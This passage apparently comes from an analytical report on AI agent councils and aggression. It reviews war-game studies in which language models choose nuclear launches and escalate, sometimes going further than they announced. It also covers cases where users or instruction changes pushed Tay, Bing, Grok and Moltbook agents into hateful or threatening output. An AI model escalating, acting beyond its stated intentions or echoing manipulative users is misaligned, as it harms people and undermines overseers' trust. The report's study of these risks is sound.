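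By the same arithmetic, persistent users could get an aggressive proposal passed without changing any agent's views. Suppose a council approves 2% of aggressive proposals only because its votes vary. A user who submits one a day has a 45% chance of getting at least one passed in a month, and ten such users together are almost certain to. A limit on resubmitting rejected proposals would be a better defence against this than a more stable persona.

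The wording of a game can also produce aggression in almost every run. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) describes a contest between two fictional nations over a resource called oranium. Only the model's side had nuclear weapons. The first nine rounds were fixed. For the last round, the model chose a level of pressure from 0 to 10, where 10 meant a nuclear launch that guaranteed victory. Touchent gave nine models the same text in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese, 30 times for each situation. The table gives the launch rates for four of the models, with English first and Japanese second.

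| Model | Losing badly | Level with the opponent | Winning easily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% / 90% | 93% / 17% | 40% / 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% / 43% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 53% / 13% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 93% | 100% / 97% |

The Claude models launched much less often in Japanese, except where their rates were already near zero or where Sonnet was losing. Japanese made little difference to GPT-5.2 and four other models that launched in most runs in every language. Other languages could increase launches. Gemini Pro launched in every French and Portuguese run when it was winning, compared with about half of the English runs.

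Claude Opus 4.6's translations could explain part of this, so Touchent kept the prompt in English and told Claude Sonnet which language to reason in. When Sonnet was winning, it launched in 93% of runs with English reasoning and 37% with Japanese. Telling it to reason at length in English had raised the rate from 40% to 93%. Its Japanese reasoning often mentioned moral costs and lost lives, which the prompt never mentioned. In the original English runs, Sonnet launched in 1 of the 13 runs where it used moral vocabulary and 11 of the 17 where it did not. This doesn't prove that the words caused the restraint, since the model wrote its reasoning and its decision together.

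Reasoning in Japanese helped only models that already hesitated, and the result covers one kind of decision, so it isn't enough reason to have council agents reason in Japanese. It does show that an operator should test a council in every language its residents use.

Touchent presented the decision as an academic game because several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. Touchent also told the models that the leadership expected them to win. The launch rates therefore show what models do when told to win a game, and probably overstate how often the same models would recommend a launch to a real government.

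A language model may also treat a council of historical figures on a micronation as a game. If so, its agents could accept proposals that they would refuse from a defence ministry. Telling the agents that real people live on the neighbouring islet might help, but it does not guarantee restraint. In the older study *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) told their models that their actions would have real-world consequences and did not mention a simulation, but the models still escalated.

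In that study, eight copies of a model ran eight nations for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions. Rivera and colleagues scored each action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear strike. All five models escalated at first, even in a "neutral" scenario with no initial attack, and none showed a significant decline in escalation over the two weeks. GPT-3.5's average score rose from 10 to 26 in the neutral scenario. The nations built up their armed forces in every scenario, and the scores sometimes jumped without warning.

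"Neutral" is only partly accurate, because the instructions gave some nations the goal of changing the world order and others the goal of preserving it. Training also mattered a great deal. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons, while a version of GPT-4 without the usual training on human preferences used them in about 7% of its actions.

### Cooperative language and aggressive moves

An overseer would get a milder impression from reading models' explanations of their decisions than from counting their moves. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik et al., 2026) compared six models with people in four crisis simulations. The models' choices were close to people's in the first rounds and diverged later. Throughout, the models justified their choices mainly in terms of stability, coordination and reducing risk, and rarely gave hostile reasons.

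Payne's models announced a move before making one, so he could measure the gap between their statements and their actions. On moves below 200 on his scale, which include nuclear signalling, Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time. On more forceful moves, from a demonstration nuclear explosion upward, it went further than it had announced in 60–70% of cases. Opponents could see this record but failed to adjust to it. A council's overseers should therefore compare each agent's statements with its votes, especially on the most serious proposals.

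### Pacifists, sociopaths and simulated discussion

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to testing personas and discussion together in a war game. In 48 teams, 214 national security experts played advisers to the US president during a confrontation with China near Taiwan. The teams first recommended rules for using force and a new AI-controlled weapon. They then chose a response after the weapon killed Chinese militia members by mistake. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the same game. In each simulation, one model wrote the entire discussion among six imaginary advisers and gave the team's decision.

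Models and experts chose about half of the 21 possible actions at similar rates. Lamparth and colleagues measured aggressiveness as the number of a team's aggressive actions minus the number of its de-escalatory ones. Teams were more aggressive when the model wrote out a discussion than when it stated a decision straight away. Writing out a discussion brought the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 closer to the experts' score, but GPT-4o tended to become more aggressive than the experts.

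Longer discussions also led the models to choose more actions in total, which can raise the score by itself. But passive options such as holding fire became less common, so the number of actions doesn't fully explain the higher score.

The researchers then described every adviser on a team as a "strict pacifist" or, in other runs, as an "aggressive sociopath". Neither description made a statistically significant difference to any model's choices in either move. On its face, this suggests that a council may not become less aggressive by relying on a Gandhi persona, or more aggressive if its residents elect Genghis Khan.

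The descriptions may have had so little effect because the imaginary advisers made short statements, rarely disagreed and hardly responded to one another. Lamparth and colleagues call this a "farcical harmony", and it persisted even when the model was told that the advisers must discuss their way to an agreement. One model wrote all six parts toward a single decision, so no pacifist had a context or a vote of its own. A council that runs each agent separately removes that limitation, and separately run agents in the car-subsidy debates did often keep to their assigned sides. The three models are also several generations old.

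More recent results show that an assigned identity can change decisions. Jensen and colleagues put different countries into otherwise identical crises. On average, the eight models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 31% of answers when advising North Korea, 20% when advising Pakistan and 10% when advising the United States. Some of this may reflect real policy, since a quarter of the answers for China in a smaller check cited its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. Unlike the label "strict pacifist", a famous name seems to bring a known record with it. Genghis Khan's record is conquest, and an agent playing him may use it as a guide even if the instructions don't mention it.

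Payne gave his leaders personalities too. The president was cautious and deliberative, while the premier was unpredictable and had a high tolerance for risk. Each model played both leaders, and he reports that its style persisted across them. However, the cautious president always led the state designated as the aggressor, so the games cannot separate the effects of personality and role. Gemini was labelled "the Madman" partly because of its remarks about using its unpredictable reputation, but those remarks partly repeated the premier's written profile.

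The clearest evidence that a persona can control a group's decision comes from medicine. *Consistent but Biased* (2026) simulated a hospital department in which one agent, the chair, made the final ruling. Given the same medical evidence, the chair ruled to operate immediately in 57% of runs without a persona, 93% with an autocratic one and 2% with an avoidant one. These personas were written as rules for deciding, whereas Lamparth and colleagues described a character. A designer who wants a pacifist agent to vote against aggression should probably give it a rule such as "vote against any proposal that threatens force" rather than just call it a pacifist. If a single chair made the decisions, users would also have only one agent to influence or replace.

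### Separating users' influence from the baseline

Outsiders cannot write to the players in any of these games. Even *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), which adapts Rivera and colleagues' design to study unlawful targeting, has six nations that respond only to one another's actions. The closest substitute for a campaign by users is a change in the scenario's wording.

Jensen and colleagues made such a change by adding sentences to their crises saying that the situation threatened the state's survival and that a strategic nuclear strike was a possible response. The share of nuclear choices rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM, with no significant change for the other five models. These modest increases came from a few sentences that each model read once. An e-resident could easily put similar sentences in a proposal.

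Short additions to a prompt can also reduce escalation. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) reran Rivera and colleagues' neutral scenario on Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. Before choosing its actions, each nation's agent had to write privately about how it could de-escalate. This instruction added fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800 and cut the average escalation score by 57%. Adding a summary of research on escalation cut the score by only 8%. Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's output is, cut it by up to 48%. Escalation still occurred in every version, and the test covered only one model, with ten runs per version. A council could easily adapt the instruction by having each agent write down a peaceful alternative before it votes.

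An experiment on user influence should use a proposal that the council sometimes accepts and sometimes rejects when no users are campaigning. If the council already approves the patrols in 95% of debates, a campaign can barely raise the approval rate, and a researcher who saw only the steered council would blame the users for the model's own tendency. GPT-5.2 in Touchent's game would be a useless test subject for this reason.

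The experiment would also need many repetitions. When Jensen and colleagues asked the same escalation question five times, a model gave the same answer every time in only 43% of cases. In 24% of cases, its answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. Suppose a campaign raises the approval rate for patrols from 20% to 35%. A researcher would need about 140 debates with the campaign and 140 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting that increase at the usual 5% significance level. The debates without the campaign should include an equal volume of ordinary proposals, with the same deadlines and in the same languages, because volume, deadlines and language could each change the votes on their own.

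## Public systems that users pushed toward hostility

Users have pushed real AI systems toward hostility in public, though never under controlled conditions. Three were chatbots: Microsoft's Tay in 2016, Microsoft's Bing in 2023 and xAI's Grok in 2025. The fourth, Moltbook, is a social network for AI agents that opened in 2026. All four produced hostile words, but none had to vote on a policy.

### Tay: copying, answering and learning

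In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that imitated a young American woman and was meant to entertain 18- to 24-year-olds. Users baited it into racist and antisemitic statements, including praise for Hitler, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). Microsoft took Tay offline within 24 hours, BBC's *Tay* reports. By then it had tweeted more than 96,000 times, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*. At more than one tweet per second, staff could not have checked them all in advance.

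Users needed only ordinary public tweets to push Tay toward hostility. Microsoft blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability. No later change to the system offers another explanation, but there is also no record of Tay's normal behaviour to compare with its first day.

A hateful tweet from Tay could have come about in three ways:

1. A user told Tay to repeat a sentence, and it did. Neowin reports that some of the shocking tweets were of this kind.
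2. A user raised a taboo subject, and Tay wrote an offensive answer of its own. It might have given the same answer an hour after launch.
3. Earlier conversations had changed Tay, so that it wrote something hateful to a later user that it would not have written at first.

Only the third process is learning. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* describes Tay as first parroting users and eventually generating racially charged conversations itself. Copying therefore cannot explain everything Tay said, but the second process could explain the rest. Microsoft has not published a count for each process, so the popular account that Tay became racist in a day may overstate how much it learned.

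Copying alone could still cause trouble on a council. If a user gets the Sun Tzu agent to repeat a slogan during a debate, the software puts that slogan into 16 other contexts, now under Sun Tzu's name.

### Bing: long conversations and a five-turn limit

In February 2023, Microsoft gave a limited group of testers a version of its Bing search engine that included a chatbot built on a large language model. O'Brien of the Associated Press reported in *Is Bing too belligerent?* that the chatbot could insult a user's looks, threaten their reputation or compare them to Hitler. In one reply, it wrote "I will not harm you unless you harm me first", which Willison (2023) used in the title of *Bing*, an early collection of such exchanges. According to GeekWire, the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose wrote that his conversation with Bing had disturbed him so much that he could not sleep.

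These users were mostly individuals in private chats, and the change happened within a single conversation. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the first week of testing, reported that the trouble arose in sessions of 15 or more questions. It gave two likely reasons. Very long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and the model sometimes reflected users' tone. Microsoft added that the second problem took a lot of prompting, so most people would not encounter it.

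Later that week, Microsoft limited users to five turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and one reply. Its stated reason was again that very long sessions could confuse the model. It also said that the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. After the fifth turn, the user had to start a new topic, and the software cleared the context.

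A persistent user could still write 50 messages a day, but Bing would have at most five of them in its context at once. This reduced how much pressure could build up, which fits the experiments in which models gave in far more often by turn 25 than by turn 5. The limit would help much less with a council that saves notes between sessions. It also did little to stop Bing from picking up a user's tone, which a model can do from the first message.

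Microsoft soon raised the limits to six turns per session and 60 per day, as Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further* reported, and later to ten and 120. Microsoft was also changing other parts of the chatbot during those weeks, according to Windows Central's *Everything new for Bing*, so even if hostility stayed rare as the limits rose, that would not rule out session length as the main cause.

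### Grok: hostile users and an order to match their tone

Grok answers when someone tags it in a public thread on the social network X, and earlier posts in the thread can influence its reply. On 8 July 2025, it praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".

One sequence began with a troll account using the name Cindy Steinberg, which called children who had died in a Texas flood "future fascists". *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) recounts how Grok then linked Jewish surnames to "anti-white" activism. A user asked which 20th-century historical figure would be best suited to deal with the problem, and Grok named Hitler. When another user asked why he would be effective, Grok described rounding people up and sending them to camps. This escalation took only a provocative post and two short questions. NPR found that neo-Nazi accounts elsewhere on X goaded Grok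 into recommending a second Holocaust.

xAI had changed Grok's instructions twice in the preceding days. Over the weekend of 4 July, it told Grok to assume that the media's subjective viewpoints were biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated. Then, at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on Monday 7 July, an update accidentally brought back a set of old instructions. They remained active for 16 hours, according to the xAI statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). xAI said it had run experiments to find the lines responsible, and it named three. They told Grok:

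- to tell it like it is, without fear of offending people who are politically correct;
- to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its reply;
- to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging.

xAI was specific about the part that users' posts had played. The instructions, it said, made Grok give priority to staying consistent with earlier posts in a thread, even hateful ones, over responding responsibly. They also made it reinforce any leanings that users had already triggered. Microsoft had treated Bing's habit of reflecting a user's tone as an unwanted side effect. xAI's old instructions required it.

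Elon Musk, who owned xAI, at first put more of the blame on users, saying Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please and be manipulated". PC Gamer reported that he later said the cause was a "system prompt regression" that let people manipulate Grok.

Critics doubted both explanations. Before xAI published its full account, Solomon Messing, a New York University researcher who had worked at Twitter, told Engadget for *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* that he thought a change in training was a more likely cause than the instructions. He noted that the instructions did not explicitly forbid Grok to talk like a Nazi. He considered user manipulation a fair point but not a full explanation of the posts. Experts who spoke to CNN also pointed to xAI's training decisions, though they had no direct knowledge of them. The Decoder reported that some of the offensive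 posts appeared without clear prompting from a user.

The timing supports xAI's account, since the worst posts appeared within a day of the Monday update. But the weekend instructions were only a few days old, and xAI also removed the line about political incorrectness on the Tuesday, so the dates cannot fully separate the effects of the two changes. A weaker version of Messing's objection also holds, because an instruction to match the tone of a thread can bring out Nazi rhetoric only if training has left the model able to produce it and fairly prone to do so. A different model might have matched the anger without bringing up the Holocaust.

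By contrast, hostile users had no obvious part in an incident two months earlier. In May, Grok answered questions about baseball, animals and taxes with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI attributed this to an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions. An operator, or somebody with an operator's access, can thus redirect a chatbot even when its users are asking about unrelated subjects.

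On a council where successful proposals join the constitution, users might be able to introduce such a mistake themselves, without waiting for the operator to make it. If it passed, a polite-sounding proposal that "members should answer residents in the spirit in which they write" would work much like the line that xAI removed.

### Moltbook: how much hostility there was

Moltbook opened in late January 2026 as a forum where officially only AI agents could post. People set up the agents and could give each one a file describing its personality. Software then prompted each agent every few hours to read the forum and decide whether to post. Within days, agents had founded a religion around crustaceans and posted manifestos declaring humanity obsolete.

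Anti-human posts were rare. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) collected 226,938 posts from the first two weeks and found anti-human content in 0.43% of those written before a security breach closed the site on 31 January, and in 0.06% of those written after it reopened on 3 February. In *Agents in the Wild*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) studied nine days of posts and comments and found 21 times as much pro-human as anti-human sentiment. They also found that adversarial posts drew six times the engagement of normal ones, so a reader who followed the most active threads would have got a darker picture of the site.

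Open quarrels were uncommon too. In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied 148,000 agents over the first month and compared them with people on Reddit. Posts were hostile toward other participants about equally often on both sites, but comments were hostile much less often on Moltbook. Most hostile comments received no reply. After a hostile post, 13.7% of comments were hostile, compared with 3.6% after other posts. Feng and colleagues call this contagion, but a divisive subject could produce both the hostile post and the hostile comments.

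*Form Without Function* (2026) reports a far lower figure, with conflict making up 0.01% of the relations between messages. But Feng and colleagues asked a language model to look for antagonism toward another agent, whereas *Form Without Function* used a classifier trained on human debates to look for disagreement with an earlier message. Neither method tests for aggressive goals, because an agent can insult others without seeking power over them.

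The averages may hide differences between topics. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) cites research that found toxicity concentrated in political and economic discussions, the kind a council is meant to hold.

### Who was directing the agents?

Humans could control what appeared on Moltbook in several ways. Li summarises two security investigations, in which the company Wiz found that about 17,000 human accounts were behind a claimed 1.5 million agents, and 404 Media found that people could post directly as any agent. A shocking manifesto might therefore have come from an agent acting alone, an agent following its owner's orders or a person posting as an agent.

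Li tried to tell these apart by timing. An agent that runs on its own schedule should post at fairly even intervals, while a person who keeps intervening should disturb the rhythm. The measure is the coefficient of variation,

$$\mathrm{CoV} = \frac{\text{standard deviation of the intervals}}{\text{average interval}}.$$

An agent that posts at intervals of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours has a coefficient of variation (CoV) of about 0.2. An agent that posts three times within half an hour and then waits most of a day has a CoV well above 1. Li counted agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. The test covered only the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, or about 18% of the total. Of these, 15.3% counted as autonomous and 54.8% as human-influenced, with the rest in between.

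None of the six viral themes that Li traced began with a clearly autonomous agent. The first anti-human post came from an agent with a CoV of 0.88, which is in the ambiguous range. Li's main evidence that people were behind that theme comes from the period after the shutdown, when owners had to log their agents in again by hand.

| Theme | Share of posts before the shutdown | Share afterwards |
|---|---|---|
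| Anti-human content | 0.43% | 0.06% |
| The phrase "my human" | 17.2% | 4.4% |
| The crustacean religion | 0.51% | 0.18% |
| Consciousness | 10.2% | 4.0% |
| Secret languages | 0.75% | 0.48% |

Anti-human posts fell the most, and Li concludes that they had depended on human effort. The second row weakens that argument, because the phrase "my human" also fell almost fourfold, yet Li attributes its use to topics that Moltbook suggested to agents, not to prompting by their owners. A steep fall after the restart is therefore not a reliable sign of human direction. The novelty may have worn off, or the owners who liked such themes may not have come back.

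Li's account of the restart is also inconsistent. Li reports in one place that agents with irregular timing returned first, making up 87.7% of those that posted in the first six hours, and treats this as confirmation of the method. Elsewhere, Li reports that agents on regular schedules resumed before human operators did. Li also acknowledges having no set of posts of known origin.

Timing can't reveal influence through an agent's personality file, which is a kind of influence that matters a great deal for a council. An owner could write "you despise humanity" into the file and then leave the agent alone. The agent would post on schedule and count as autonomous, although a person had chosen its hostility. The broad finding that people were heavily involved is still convincing because the security failures also support it, but the exact percentages are less reliable.

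Sources differ somewhat on how concentrated that involvement was. *Form Without Function* found 106,916 X accounts linked to agents, nearly all of them to just one agent each, and concluded that there were no bot farms. But 71% of those accounts had neither a profile picture nor a description, and one person can open many accounts. Li found that four Moltbook accounts wrote 32% of the comments in the early data, almost all on one day and often within seconds of one another on the same post. In the earlier example, which was invented, ten residents wrote 71% of a council's proposals, and Moltbook shows that a few accounts can in fact take over much of a discussion when nothing limits how often they write.

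### Why hostile posts had so little effect on other agents

Posting a lot of text on a forum does not necessarily change the agents that read it. *Form Without Function* found that about 65% of the comments on Moltbook were unrelated in content to the message they answered, and that 86% of threads never went beyond direct replies to the post. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found that agents adapted little to one another and that no lasting influencers emerged.

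Feng and colleagues report that popularity changed agents. For 71% of the 9,214 agents they could compare, posts written after the agent's most upvoted post were less like its stated persona than posts written before it. However, agents in general moved away from their personas in their writing over the first week. Upvotes may have sped that up, or the later posts may have differed only because they were later.

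Li goes further and argues that human influence fades within a couple of replies. Threads started by human-influenced agents averaged 24 comments, compared with 15 for autonomous agents, but the messages shrank from 119 words in the opening post to 16 words two levels down. Li calls this a forgetting mechanism. However, the evidence is mostly about message length, and a 16-word reply can still fully endorse a manifesto.

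The low level of hostility on Moltbook is therefore only mildly reassuring about councils. Agents there could ignore a belligerent post and usually did, which seems to have protected the forum. Thomson's procedure for Sensay Island requires every member to read and respond to each statement before voting, so members can't ignore a belligerent one.

### What nobody could compare

Grok's hostility may have required both its users and xAI, so asking which one caused it may be the wrong question. The invented figures below show how often a chatbot might write something hateful under four conditions.

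| | Neutral thread | Hostile thread |
|---|---|---|
| Old instructions | 0.1% | 1% |
| New instructions | 0.5% | 20% |

Hostile users alone add 0.9 percentage points here and the new instructions alone add 0.4, but together they add 19.9. Musk could truthfully say that users had manipulated the chatbot, even if his critics were also right to say that it had been safe enough until the company changed it. xAI had the means to produce a table like this by replaying the same threads under both sets of instructions. In its statement, it mentions experiments of roughly this kind but gives no rates.

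The other cases lack a comparison for different reasons. Hostile users reached Tay almost as soon as it launched. Microsoft changed Bing's limits and the chatbot itself over the same few weeks. The Moltbook shutdown changed both which owners took part and what they did. Also, in all three chatbot cases, the main account of the cause comes from the company responsible, which has a reason to blame "a coordinated attack" or stray old code rather than a flaw in how it trained its model.

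Incident reports also leave out failed attempts, such as when a chatbot refuses to praise Hitler. Tay posted about 96,000 tweets, so even if only one in a thousand had been hateful, there would still have been 96 to screenshot. Some of Bing's testers were deliberately exploring its limits, and Microsoft thanked them for it, so their conversations are weak evidence of how often Bing would threaten an ordinary user.

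A random sample solves part of this problem. *Asking Grok* (2026) collected 169,137 pairs of user posts and Grok replies from 7 March to 28 May 2025. Such a sample could show what share of replies mentioned "white genocide" in May and how often Grok refused hostile requests. It ends six weeks before the Hitler posts, so it cannot show how common such replies or refusals were in July.

A council that debates in public could supply such figures from the start. It would have to publish every proposal, whether passed or rejected, who submitted it, and every change to the agents' instructions. Outsiders could then see whether a vote for armed patrols came on the campaigners' first attempt or their four-hundredth, and whether the operator had edited an agent's persona the week before.
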